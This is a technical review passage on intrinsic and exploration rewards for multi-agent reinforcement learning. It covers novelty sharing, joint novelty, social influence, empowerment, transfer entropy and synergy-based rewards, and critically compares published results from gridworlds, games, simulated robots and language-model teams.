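Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, tested agents in three gridworlds where one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open for another. Agents rewarded only for their own novelty solved none of them. Results improved when each agent's reward was the sum of all the agents' novelty, and improved further with an added reward for influencing what teammates go on to explore. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is still low when both agents are in familiar places, even if they are rarely in those two places at the same time.

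### Sharing what others have explored

To avoid duplicated work, Iqbal and Sha make each agent's reward depend on where its teammates have been. Suppose Robot A has visited a corridor eight times and Robot B once, so the corridor's novelty is 0.23 for A and 1 for B. The table shows the reward each robot gets for being there under four rules.

| Reward | Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | own novelty | 0.23 | 1 |
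| Minimum | the lowest novelty that the place has for any agent | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Covering | own novelty, but only if it is above the team's average | 0 | 1 |
| Burrowing | own novelty, but only if it is below the team's average | 0.23 | 0 |

In symbols, if *fⱼ*(*oᵢ*) is how novel agent *i*'s observation would be to agent *j*, the minimum reward is

reward of agent *i* = min[ *f₁*(*oᵢ*), …, *fₙ*(*oᵢ*) ]

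Burrowing keeps A exploring in its own direction, even though it rewards A for going where it has already been. A room that A has just discovered is also less novel to A than to B, so A keeps earning rewards as it goes deeper, while B earns more by going somewhere else. A fifth rule, leader-follower, gives one agent the burrowing reward and the others the covering reward.

Iqbal and Sha tried all five on a grid with hidden treasures. They also tried an adaptive method, which trains a separate set of policies with each reward and learns from the task reward which set to use. The table shows the number of treasures two agents found, averaged over six runs.

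| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every treasure | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| All collect the same treasure | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Each collect its own treasure | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |

Independent novelty failed almost completely when the agents needed to spread out, but it was the best choice when they had to converge on one treasure. Burrowing showed the opposite pattern. Choosing one of these rewards therefore means guessing how the team should explore, and a wrong guess can be worse than no coordination.

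The adaptive method doesn't require guessing in advance which rewards will work, but it has to spend part of its training on the wrong ones. When three agents had to collect the same treasure, it found an average of 1.80 treasures, compared with 3.00 for leader-follower.

Sharing counts in this way helps agents divide up a map. It wouldn't help the two robots with buttons much, because none of these rules rewards agents for reaching a new combination of familiar places.

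### Novelty of the joint state

The direct solution is to measure novelty for the whole team. Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, join all the agents' observations into one and give every agent the same reward:

reward of every agent = task reward + β × *L* × *E*

*L* measures how new the joint observation is compared with everything seen since training began. It equals max[*e*(new) − α*e*(old), 0], where *e* is the error from random network distillation and α is a scaling factor, so agents earn it for moving from a familiar situation to a less familiar one. *E* is larger the more the new observation differs from earlier ones in the same episode, which stops agents from earning much by staying in one spot. With this reward, the two robots have 10,000 situations to discover together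 instead of 100 each, and pressing both buttons is one of them.

Toquebiau and colleagues' first test is an enlarged version of the climbing game. Each agent moves along a line of 40 positions, and the team's reward depends on the combination of their positions. With four agents, there are about 2.6 million combinations. A narrow peak is worth 12, while a broad slope leads the agents toward a combination worth 0. They trained teams with QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, and ran each version 11 times. Teams rewarded for joint novelty found the peak in 8 runs, teams with no exploration reward in 2, and teams whose agents were each rewarded for their own novelty in none. This gap is probably too large to be luck.

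In another task, two simulated robots earned 10 per step if both stood on red landmarks, 2 if both stood on blue and 1 if both stood on yellow. A robot standing alone on blue or yellow still earned the team 0.5, which gave teams an incentive to choose those colours. Teams rewarded for joint novelty reached red in more than half of the runs. Without it, teams nearly always ended up on blue. Teams rewarded for local novelty reached red in only two runs and often left just one robot on a landmark. But when the robots had to push a box to a corner, joint and local novelty worked equally well, because one robot could push the box alone.

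Other researchers have had less success with joint novelty. When Iqbal and Sha rewarded rare combinations of positions in their treasure hunt, agents learned less efficiently than with the adaptive method. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) got better results by measuring novelty separately for each agent. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of estimating joint novelty over so many dimensions.

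These results don't necessarily conflict. The team will find every treasure if some robot visits each place, wherever the others are at the time. Rewarding joint novelty would push two robots to search 10,000 combinations of positions when they only need to cover 100 places. Joint novelty makes more sense when the reward depends on a particular combination, as with the red landmarks or the buttons.

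Either kind of novelty can run out too soon. *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails* (2025) considers tasks with several doors in a row, where agents have to press the first buttons in every episode before they can explore what lies beyond. After enough episodes, the first buttons are no longer novel, and agents lose their reason to go back to them. In preliminary gridworld experiments, a novelty reward based on all past visits worked well on simple maps but worse on maps that forced agents to backtrack. Giving this reward only for an agent's first visit to a place in each episode restored performance. The loss of novelty doesn't seem to fully explain this result, since limiting the reward to first visits can only take rewards away and doesn't make the first buttons novel again. Perhaps the limit helps by reducing the reward for wandering back and forth elsewhere.

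### Each agent's contribution to exploration

Joint novelty has the same credit problem as any team reward. If Robot A tours its room while Robot B stands still, the joint state keeps changing and B earns as much as A. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* applies the idea of the difference reward to this problem. The default is that the agent stays where it was a step ago:

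reward of agent *i* = log *p*(*oᵢ* now | others' observations now) − log *p*(*oᵢ* one step ago | others' observations now)

The formula measures how much more likely the agent's new observation is than its old one, given what its teammates observe. To estimate this, the algorithm compresses each observation into four numbers and counts the earlier observations in its memory that lie close to it. The teammates' observations affect only the distance that counts as close.

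The written definition rewards an agent for moving to an observation that fits its teammates' behaviour, but the published algorithm reverses the sign before giving the reward. Suppose 2 earlier observations lie near the agent's new one and 8 lie near its old one. The formula gives about −1.2, but the algorithm turns this into a reward of about 1.5. If the agent moves the other way, toward the more familiar observation, the reward is only about 0.3. So the experiments seem to have rewarded something closer to novelty than to agreement with teammates.

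The main test compared the counterfactual reward with *local entropy*, which rewards each agent for observations unlike its own earlier ones. Simulated rovers had to observe distant targets, and each target needed several rovers at the same time. With two targets, local entropy did moderately well and the counterfactual reward did better. With one target that needed every rover in a team of three to six, local entropy failed, but teams using the counterfactual reward still scored highly. In these rover tests, the exploration reward also depended on a target's value whenever a rover came within range of it, which gave a hint about the task. The counterfactual reward also did better in three small games against an adversary, where there was no such hint.

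These results, each averaged over ten runs, show that the reward beats purely individual exploration, a fairly weak baseline. The paper doesn't compare it with joint novelty, so it is unclear how much the counterfactual part adds. The reward's estimates also become less accurate as teams grow, which is when assigning credit matters most.

### Effects that separate predictions can't explain

Most new combinations of positions are useless. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis et al., 2020) therefore rewards agents only for effects that they wouldn't have had by acting one after the other. To open a bottle, for example, one hand has to hold the base while the other twists the cap. If the first hand lets go before the other twists, the whole bottle turns.

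Each agent first practises alone with random actions, and a model learns to predict what its actions do to the object. The reward then chains the two models together:

reward = distance between the object's actual next state and *f_B*(*f_A*(state, A's action), B's action)

Suppose two robot arms lift opposite ends of a heavy bar. The models were trained only on one arm acting at a time, so they might predict that the bar rises by 5 cm. If it rises by 25 cm, the arms earn a reward of 20, the difference in centimetres. If one arm nudges the bar while the other moves without touching it, the prediction is about right and they earn almost nothing. Chitnis and colleagues call these joint effects synergistic, but their reward is based on the distance between physical states, not on synergy in the information-theoretic sense.

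Chitnis and colleagues tested the reward on six simulated tasks that need two agents, including opening a bottle, lifting a bar and playing soccer, with a task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Agents with the added reward learned with up to five times fewer samples than agents with the task reward alone. This figure excludes each agent's 100,000 samples of solo practice. Rewarding ordinary prediction error led to worse performance than giving no exploration reward, because agents learned to exploit the prediction model's errors instead of working together. When the researchers removed the task reward, the agents still acted jointly, but in ways that didn't solve the task.

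The method suits tasks where partial cooperation has a visible effect, since even a clumsy joint lift moves the bar more than the models predict. It would help less with the two robots and their buttons, because nothing surprising happens until the door opens, which makes this reward as hard to find as the task reward. A single policy also controlled both agents and could see the full state, which makes coordination easier than it is for robots that see only their own rooms.

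### Exploring without losing what the team has learned

An exploration reward can damage a team that already works well. Suppose two robots have learned to carry a table together, and one of them leaves to explore something new. The table falls and the team's return drops. Training then changes the other robot's policy too, although its behavior didn't cause the drop. Son and colleagues argue that coordination can collapse in this way.

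The usual safeguard is to choose a good weight β for the exploration reward, but results can be sensitive to this choice. In one of Son and colleagues' tasks, two groups of four agents start at opposite ends of a narrow corridor and have to swap sides. The task reward is based on each agent's distance from its goal, so heading straight for the goal looks best even when it causes a jam. A weight of 0.1 worked well, while 0.02 and 1 both did worse.

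Their method, EFXplorer, treats task performance as a constraint instead:

maximize the agents' total exploration reward, subject to: task return ≥ task return of a reference policy

The reference is usually the policy from the previous round of training. To solve this problem, the method borrows the *epigraph form* from optimization theory, which adds an extra variable for the level that the objective should reach. Here the variable is an exploration budget for each agent, which works more like a target. For each action, the algorithm calculates

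min[ task progress, exploration surplus ]

Task progress is how much better an action is for the task than the reference policy's average. The surplus is the exploration reward the agent can still expect, minus its remaining budget. EFXplorer trains the agent on the smaller of the two. Suppose an action has a task progress of −0.2 and a surplus of 3. A weighted sum with β = 0.1 would encourage the action, since −0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.1. EFXplorer discourages it because the minimum is −0.2.

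The budgets rise gradually. After each round, the algorithm looks for episodes that beat a running standard for task performance, picks the one with the most exploration, and moves the budgets toward what the agents achieved in it. An agent gets a larger exploration reward for reaching a state that would take a long time to reach from anywhere it has already been in the episode.

Son and colleagues prove that the task return can't fall if every action the new policy might take is at least as good for the task as the reference policy's average. Training only approximates this condition from samples, so the guarantee doesn't fully hold in practice. Also, when an agent is far enough below its exploration budget, training follows the exploration reward even for an action that hurts the task, because the surplus is still the smaller quantity. This may be useful in the corridor, because agents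 made short detours that lowered their task reward but avoided collisions.

Over five runs per task, EFXplorer outperformed other cooperative methods on benchmarks that included simulated combat, navigation and carrying a load. It also performed well across tasks where the weighted sum's results depended heavily on β. It still needs tuning, because adjusting the budgets slowly worked better for balancing a load, while adjusting them quickly worked better in the corridor.

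### When curiosity gets in the way

The most useful negative evidence comes from Schäfer's (2019) master's dissertation, *Curiosity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Schäfer added three kinds of curiosity to two learning algorithms on four small tasks, both separately for each agent and jointly for the team. Curiosity did not help in the original tasks, where agents received informative rewards at every step. It hardly affected independent Q-learning, and it made MADDPG, which adjusts policies directly using centralized critics, less stable and slightly worse on three of the four tasks.

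Curiosity didn't help more when agents could see only their immediate surroundings, although Schäfer had expected it to. Partial observability alone therefore doesn't seem to be a good reason to add an exploration reward.

The result changed when agents received a reward only once per episode. MADDPG alone learned nothing useful, but adding curiosity let it learn the intended behaviour on most tasks. It still did worse than with rewards at every step. Curiosity rewards based on visit counts helped most, possibly because they faded quickly and stopped interfering. The study used three runs per condition and appears to have kept one curiosity weight throughout, so some of the negative results might disappear with tuning. They still show that adding curiosity can hurt performance when a task already gives enough feedback.

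More stable rewards don't necessarily mean that agents have learned better. In a game where three agents chase a faster one, curiosity made the rewards more stable, apparently because the chasers never learned to chase properly and the faster agent escaped more often.

Curiosity rewards can also draw agents to noise. Burda and colleagues, whom Schäfer cites, call this the *noisy-TV problem*. If an agent tries to predict a fair coin toss, its best forecast is 50%, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains. Random static on a screen is also unpredictable, so a robot rewarded for prediction error can end up watching it instead of searching the building. Counting visits doesn't help if every pattern of static looks like a new place. Schäfer built noisy versions of the tasks but left the experiments to future work.

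In a team, the problem could spread. Under joint novelty, one robot in front of a flickering screen would make every joint observation look new, so all its teammates would earn rewards too. Chitnis and colleagues' basic reward has the same weakness, since a random event also makes the chained prediction wrong. Their second version should be more robust because it compares the chained prediction with that of a model trained on both agents together. Neither model can predict the noise, so most of its effect should cancel out.

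### When an exploration reward is worth adding

An exploration reward makes most sense when a team almost never succeeds by chance and nobody can show it how. It also helps when feedback leads agents into a trap, as with the landmarks and the corridor. If success depends on a combination of positions or actions, joint novelty or a reward for joint effects is the natural choice. If agents mainly need to spread out, sharing visit counts is simpler. In either case, it is safer if the reward fades or gives way to the task reward. Some curiosity rewards are designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

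A team that already succeeds occasionally may not need a reward for exploring. The language-model teams that sorted private numbers learned to share those numbers without one.

The maze teams needed help, and demonstrations provided it. Chitnis and colleagues note that researchers who train two-armed robots often use human demonstrations for the same reason. Demonstrations lead agents directly to behaviour that works, without leaving a second reward that competes with the task. But somebody must already know a good solution, and the team may never look for a better one.

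None of these studies compares demonstrations with exploration rewards on the same task, so choosing between them is a matter of judgment. The exploration results come from grids, games and simulated robots. For a team of language models, it isn't obvious what should count as a new joint state, because with simple counting almost any rewording of a message would qualify.

The success of rewarding joint novelty partly supports the claim that task rewards fail to produce internal structure. In 9 of 11 runs, four agents trained on the task reward alone never found the best combination. But the exploration reward was for trying new combinations in general, and the agents still needed the task reward to learn which one to keep.

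## Rewarding influence and information flow between agents

A reward for joint novelty goes up when two robots reach a new combination of positions, even if they ignore each other. Some researchers have therefore tried to reward the dependence between agents directly. Their rewards measure how much one agent affects another's actions, the places it can reach, or its control over its own future. These rewards would be the natural remedy if task rewards really failed to produce internal structure.

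### The social influence reward

Suppose Robot A turns left at a junction, and Robot B sees this and turns right. Would B have turned right whatever A did? Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, base A's reward on the answer, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Hold fixed everything that B sees and remembers at that moment.
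2. Work out how likely B is to take each of its actions, given what A actually did.
3. Work out the same probabilities for every action A could have taken and average them, giving more weight to the actions that A was more likely to take. The average describes how B would behave if it took no account of A.
4. Reward A for the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

The usual measure of this difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

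influence of A on B = Σ over B's actions *b* of p(*b* | A's action) × log₂[ p(*b* | A's action) / p(*b*) ]

Here p(*b*) is the average from step 3. The influence is zero if B ignores A. With several teammates, the algorithm adds up A's influence on each of them and combines the total with A's task reward:

reward of A = α × A's task reward + β × A's total influence

The first step separates influence from coincidence. If both robots turn left because both can see smoke on the right, their actions match but neither caused the other's. When the algorithm replaces A's action with a right turn, the smoke is still there, so B's action probabilities don't change and A gets no influence reward.

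The influence, averaged over the actions that A takes in a given situation, equals the mutual information between A's action and B's. So on average, the reward encourages agents to make their actions as informative as possible about each other's. Jaques and colleagues reward the influence of each action instead of the average because this shows an agent which of its actions had influence.

### When a partner copies

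Suppose A goes to the left or right half of a building with equal probability, and B copies A's choice 90% of the time. Without knowing A's choice, B is equally likely to go either way, so A's influence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

Whether copying is useful depends on the task. The robots should copy each other when they have to open a heavy door together, but copying is nearly always a mistake when they have to search both halves.

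| B's response to A | Influence reward | Robots cover both halves | Robots meet at the same door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 10% | 90% |
| Does the opposite 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 90% | 10% |
| Ignores A | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The influence reward is the same in the first two rows, so it doesn't distinguish a team that divides the building well from one that always searches the same half.

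The influence reward also favours rare actions. If A goes left 90% of the time and B still copies 90% of A's choices, going left earns A only about 0.04 bits, because B would probably have gone left anyway. Going right earns about 1.79 bits. An agent can therefore earn this reward by doing one thing most of the time and another only when it has something to signal.

### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents, with individual rewards, on the apple games Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, one agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still. Its teammates wandered about while they waited. When it set off, an agent that couldn't see the apples could infer that some had grown, which changed what that agent was likely to do next.

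In this first experiment, influence went in only one direction. Some agents acted first and were rewarded for influencing the rest, which saw their actions before responding. The algorithm also required direct access to the responding agents' policies.

In the second experiment, every agent could send one symbol at each step. Each agent had one policy for choosing actions, trained only on its task reward, and another for choosing symbols, which could also be trained on the influence reward. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the symbol policy on the influence reward alone.

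In the third, each agent learned to predict its teammates' next actions and used these predictions to estimate its own influence, so it no longer needed access to their policies. It was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions for the others were less reliable. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together.

The table gives the five agents' combined reward at the end of training. It includes inequity aversion, which penalizes unequal rewards, for comparison.

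| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the task reward alone, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The third version did best in Cleanup and worst of the three in Harvest, so a designer couldn't have picked the right one in advance.

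In a smaller test, the influence reward worked as intended. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either free it or eat from an endless supply of apples. Agents trained on the task reward never opened the box, while those with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. A trapped agent can't do much, so freeing it has a large effect on its behaviour. Locking a free agent in a box would also have a large effect, but the game didn't offer that option.

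The results warrant some caution because they come from the best settings found for each method, with five training runs each. In Harvest, the researchers also excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer eater makes the group's score misleadingly high. The influence methods still scored higher when they weighted the scores by how equally agents shared the apples. In the best setting for the first Cleanup experiment, agents also received a reward for being influenced, so part of the improvement may come from making them more responsive.

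The comparison is also with agents trained on individual rewards. When Jaques and colleagues instead gave each agent its own reward plus 0.85 times everyone else's, total reward rose in both games. In Cleanup, however, every solution that scored more than 20 left at least one agent with no reward. That may be acceptable for a team in which some members clean and others eat. The experiments show that selfish agents benefit from an influence reward, but not that a team with a shared task reward needs one.

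### Useful messages

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent could influence others' actions in harmful ways, but argue that influence through symbols is safer because a listener can ignore them. The listener's actions are trained only on the task reward, so it should respond to a symbol only if doing so helps it earn more reward.

"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that agents benefit from being influenced. In support, it reports that agents who were influenced more also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and training runs. However, settings that make training go well might raise both influence and reward. The paper also reports a strong link between the symbol one agent sends and another agent's next action, but only at steps with above-average influence,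 which made up less than 10% of the total. Selecting steps for high influence makes a strong link rather likely.

The argument also applies only to the listener's own reward. In Harvest, a symbol meaning "apples over here" helps the agent that hears it but may also help the group deplete the apples. A listener that is still learning can also respond to useless symbols for a while. The argument is stronger when all agents share a team reward, because anything that increases the listener's reward then increases the team's.

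### Influence on where teammates can go

Standing on a switch that holds a door open may not change what a teammate tries to do, but it changes where the teammate ends up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward this kind of influence. Each agent also gets the task reward and a novelty reward for its own exploration. Their first method, EITI, adds

reward of A = log[ p(B's next state | both agents' states and actions) / p(B's next state | B's own state and action) ]

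Suppose B has often tried to walk through the door, and A was on the switch in 10% of those attempts. Predicted from B's state and action alone, B's chance of getting through is 10%. With A on the switch, the chance is 100%, so A earns log₂(1 / 0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits when B gets through. In most other places, A's position doesn't affect B's movements, so A earns nothing. The reward is therefore concentrated on the switch and the door, among hundreds of cells.

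Some doors lead nowhere useful. The second method, EDTI, accounts for this by weighting A's influence by the value of the state B reaches:

reward of A = B's novelty reward + γ × [ 1 − p(B's next state | B alone) / p(B's next state | both) ] × value of the next state to B

In the example, the part in square brackets is 1 − 0.1 / 1 = 0.9. If the room behind the door is worth 10 to B, A earns about 9 for helping B through it, if we ignore the discount and B's novelty reward. If the room is worth nothing, A earns nothing for its influence. The value includes B's future novelty rewards as well as the task reward, so every unexplored room looks valuable at first.

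Wang and colleagues compared EITI and EDTI in a maze with three rooms behind doors, where only one room brought a task reward. A switch on the near side opened all three doors, and each room had a switch for its own door. Only two of the six switch-door pairs helped the agents reach the reward. After 7,400 rounds of training, EITI still rewarded all three doors equally. EDTI's rewards were noisy at first, but by then they were clearly higher for the two useful pairs, and its agents performed better.

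EITI did better when every interaction was useful. In one such task, two agents had to push a box that neither could move alone. Both influence methods learned this quickly, while the other methods rarely earned a reward. In a simpler maze with a single door, EITI and EDTI both learned the solution, but agents given both the social influence reward and a novelty reward did not. Influence over a teammate's choices was apparently the wrong thing to reward when the obstacle was a closed door. Wang and colleagues ran each method five times, all in small grid worlds.

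### Sharing in a teammate's gains

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine these ideas in one formula:

reward of A = sum over teammates of [ α × influence + β × influence × teammate's reward + γ × change in teammate's expected return ]

The α term is the social influence reward, and the γ term resembles EDTI. The β term is new. If B copies A 90% of the time, the influence is 0.53 bits regardless of the reward B then receives. Under the β term, however, A earns 0.53 if B receives a reward of 1 and nothing if B receives 0. In this study, a teammate's reward includes its reward for novelty.

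The test was a game in which four agents each receive a supply of items. At every step, an agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, explore or do nothing. Exploring earns no direct reward but eventually increases everyone's supply. Raising production by one level takes 2,000 successful attempts, and an attempt is guaranteed to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same time.

Agents trained on the task reward alone got worse over time. Adding a novelty reward helped, and adding any one of the three influence terms helped more. The β term gave the highest total reward and the most consistent results. It also seems to have produced a division of labour, in which two agents did most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed.

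The α term led to the most exploration, although it gave agents no share of their teammates' novelty rewards. Kölle and colleagues found this surprising. The result suggests that rewarding an agent for others' discoveries isn't necessary if every agent is already curious.

The evidence is limited to one small game with three training runs per method. The influence methods also had a message channel that the two simpler methods seem to have lacked. The comparison therefore needed a version with the channel but without the influence reward.

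### Matching neighbours' expectations

An agent can also help its teammates by being predictable. If B can tell that A is heading for the nearest goal, B can go to a different one. In *ELIGN*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) reward agents for doing what their neighbours expect:

reward of A = −average over neighbours of the distance between A's actual next observation and the neighbour's prediction of it

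In practice, agent A can't access its neighbours' predictions, so it substitutes its own prediction model, limited to the part of the scene that both agents can see. The average includes A itself. Against opponents, the method reverses the sign of the reward, so agents are rewarded for being unpredictable.

Curiosity based on prediction error rewards an agent for surprises, whereas Ma and colleagues reward almost exactly the opposite. In their main tests, agents had to spread out to occupy a set of goals while seeing only their immediate surroundings. The table shows average task rewards. The first figure in each pair is for agents trained with a reward based only on their own predictions, and the second is for agents trained with a reward that includes their neighbours.

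| Agents | Task reward only | Curiosity | Expectation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 identical | 139 | 134 / 125 | 156 / 141 |
| 5 identical | 460 | 458 / 497 | 498 / 489 |
| 4 of two types | 284 | 286 / 262 | 292 / 312 |
| 6 of two types | 617 | 703 / 695 | 647 / 639 |

Expectation matching did best in the first three rows, though its lead over curiosity was negligible with five identical agents. With six agents, three large and slow and three small and fast, curiosity did clearly better. Ma and colleagues suggest that many neighbours with different sizes and speeds are harder to predict, and that the prediction errors produce misleading rewards. The substitute model could add to the problem, since what a fast agent expects of itself is a poor guide to what a slow neighbour expects. In two other experiments, performance tended to fall when the researchers added noise to the predictions.

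There is some direct evidence that expectation matching improves coordination. When agents started at equal distances from all the goals, those trained only on the task reward tended to head for the same goal, while those trained with expectation matching divided the goals between them. The agents trained with expectation matching also did better on average than those without the added reward when paired with partners from other training runs. However, an agent that never moves is also easy to predict, so the task reward must make standing still unattractive.

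### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the capacity of an agent's actions to affect what it will later sense. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the two:

empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later observation)

A robot that can reliably reach any one of eight distinguishable places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. It has zero bits if its actions make no difference, for example because it is locked in a cupboard.

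Unlike the social influence reward, empowerment counts effects an agent could have but doesn't currently produce. Suppose B copies A 90% of the time but A always goes left. A's influence reward is zero because its actions never vary, but its empowerment over B is still 0.53 bits because it could start choosing at random.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the idea to several agents by treating them like radio stations that broadcast at the same time. Engineers call this an *interference channel*. Each agent's actions are a signal sent to its own future, and the other agents' actions are interference. For a single sensor reading,

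empowerment = ½ log₂[ 1 + strength of own signal / (sensor noise + interference) ]

With a signal of 3, noise of 1 and no interference, an agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If a teammate adds interference of 2, the agent's empowerment falls to half a bit.

The full method first approximates how small actions by each agent would change every agent's future. It then finds the best signal for each agent in turn, given what the others are currently sending, and repeats this until no agent can gain by changing its signal alone. Finally, each agent takes the action that most increases either its own empowerment (an *egoistic* agent) or that of one chosen teammate (an *altruistic* agent).

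In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums, each able to apply a turning force only at its own hinge. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright and held the weaker one down. When they had similar strength, both could end up upright. If the right pendulum was altruistic, the left one could swing upright even when it was too weak to do so alone.

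The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents whose basic rules made them turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock ended up flying the same way, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. Egoistic agents formed two streams flying in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 with one leader and the rest altruistic toward it, the rest lined up together and the leader flew in the opposite direction.

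These agents showed organized behaviour without being given a task, but they didn't learn it. The method calculated their actions from known equations of motion, and combining empowerment with a task reward was left for future work. The results are also hard to call teamwork. One pendulum holding another down is a strong and stable dependence between agents, but whether it is useful depends entirely on what the designer wants. The same is true of two streams flying in opposite directions.

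### Selecting robots for information structure

Researchers tried to get coordination from information alone well before deep learning. They mostly used artificial evolution, which creates many random controllers, keeps those that score highest on some measure, and varies them to produce the next generation.

In 2006, Olaf Sporns and Max Lungarella evolved coordinated behaviour in a simulated creature by selecting for statistical structure in its sensory signals. That year, Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues evolved a snake-like robot made of connected modules. They selected for coordination between the modules' movements over time, measured from the movements alone. The robots moved in a regular way and coped well with difficult terrain, although the group had not selected them for travelling. Prokopenko's group called the approach *information-driven evolutionary design*, hoping that selecting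 for general properties of information could replace a separate measure of success at each task.

Flocking was another common test. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes 2019 work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep open as many visually different futures as possible. They stayed together, flew in the same direction and avoided collisions. The empowered flock had a similar goal but split into opposing streams, perhaps because its agents measured only their own heading, while Charlesworth and Turner's saw their neighbours. So a designer who rewards information still has to decide which information counts, and that choice can determine whether the flock stays together.

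A snake robot is a fairly easy case for rewards based on influence or information flow, because its modules share one body and regular movement of a long body tends to carry it somewhere. Separate robots searching a building could coordinate their movements perfectly without finding anyone.

### Transfer entropy as a reward

*Transfer entropy* measures how much one agent's present helps to predict another's future, beyond what the other's own present already reveals:

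transfer entropy from A to B = I(A now; B next | B now)

Longer versions of transfer entropy include more of each agent's past. Transfer entropy is directional, unlike mutual information, but unlike the social influence reward, it doesn't account for what would have happened if A had acted differently. Suppose both agents turn when they see smoke, and A sees it one step before B. A's turn then predicts B's, so the transfer entropy is positive even if B never looks at A.

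In 2008, Joseph Lizier, Prokopenko and colleagues used transfer entropy to select modules for a simulated snake robot. They described this as the first known use of transfer entropy to evolve such a system. Waves of information travelled along the evolved robot's body.

Averaged over time, the EITI reward of Wang and colleagues is transfer entropy over a single step. It is the information that A's state and action give about B's next state, beyond what B's own state and action give. The paper's experiments are therefore evidence that rewarding transfer entropy can help a team explore, and the maze with three doors shows the main weakness of doing so.

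### Synergy as a reward

Synergy, the information that agents carry only jointly, is harder to reward because it is difficult to calculate. *FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute. In this system, a small network learns to design teams of language models step by step, choosing a set of operators, such as a reasoning prompt or a program writer, and deciding which ones send their output to which. The reward trains only this network, and the language models don't change.

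Whenever several messages go to the same operator, the designing network receives a reward meant to represent their synergy:

reward = combined information − unique information of each message − redundant information, or 0 if this is negative

FlowMAS estimates all of these quantities from similarity in meaning rather than from probabilities. It turns each message and the correct answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. This *cosine similarity* is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. FlowMAS uses the similarity between the answer and the sum of the messages as a proxy for the combined information. The lowest similarity between any single message and the answer is the proxy for redundancy, and any similarity a message has above that minimum counts as unique information.

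For two messages, the formula simplifies to

reward = similarity of the combined messages to the answer − similarity of the better message to the answer

Suppose each message has a similarity of 0.6 to the answer. If the messages are identical, combining them adds nothing and the reward is 0. If they are unrelated to each other, their sum has a similarity of about 0.85, so the reward is about 0.25.

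The measure seems closer to rewarding a varied set of relevant messages, which isn't synergy in the usual sense. An encrypted message and its key are a standard example of pure synergy, but if neither resembles the answer, their sum doesn't either and the reward is 0. By contrast, two messages that both state the answer, surrounded by different irrelevant text, could earn a reward because the irrelevant parts partly cancel out. Wang, Liang and colleagues fairly describe the measure as inspired by information decomposition.

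A second reward is higher when the messages are less alike, regardless of the answer. A third, for curiosity, encourages the network to try unfamiliar designs. The table shows how removing or replacing the first two rewards affected accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and the score on multi-step questions (HotpotQA). All the teams used the small Llama 3.1 8B model.

| Rewards for messages | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
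|---|---|---|
| Synergy substitute and dissimilarity | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Neither | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Similarity to the answer | 84.2 | 68.5 |
| O-information | 84.9 | 70.6 |
| Another language model's judgment | 84.9 | 69.3 |

The improvement on HotpotQA is probably not just noise, since repeated trials typically differed by only about one point. Rewarding only similarity to the answer didn't help, so something about the combination of messages seems to matter. But the comparison removes both rewards together, so it doesn't show how much the synergy substitute contributed. O-information, which is arguably a better measure of the balance between synergy and redundancy, helped less.

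There is therefore little evidence for using synergy as a reward. FlowMAS provides indirect support, but its measure misses the clearest cases of synergy, and it doesn't show what would happen if the agents themselves learned from a synergy reward. Riedl and Rosas suggest that rewards shaped for coordination would increase synergy, but this has yet to be tested directly. A direct test would train the same team with and without such a reward and use a separate measure to compare the results.

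### Dependence without benefit

The main objection to all these rewards is that information flow measures how much agents depend on each other, not whether the dependence helps. The copying robots earn 0.53 bits whether or not the copying helps, and the stronger pendulum gains control by taking it from the weaker one.

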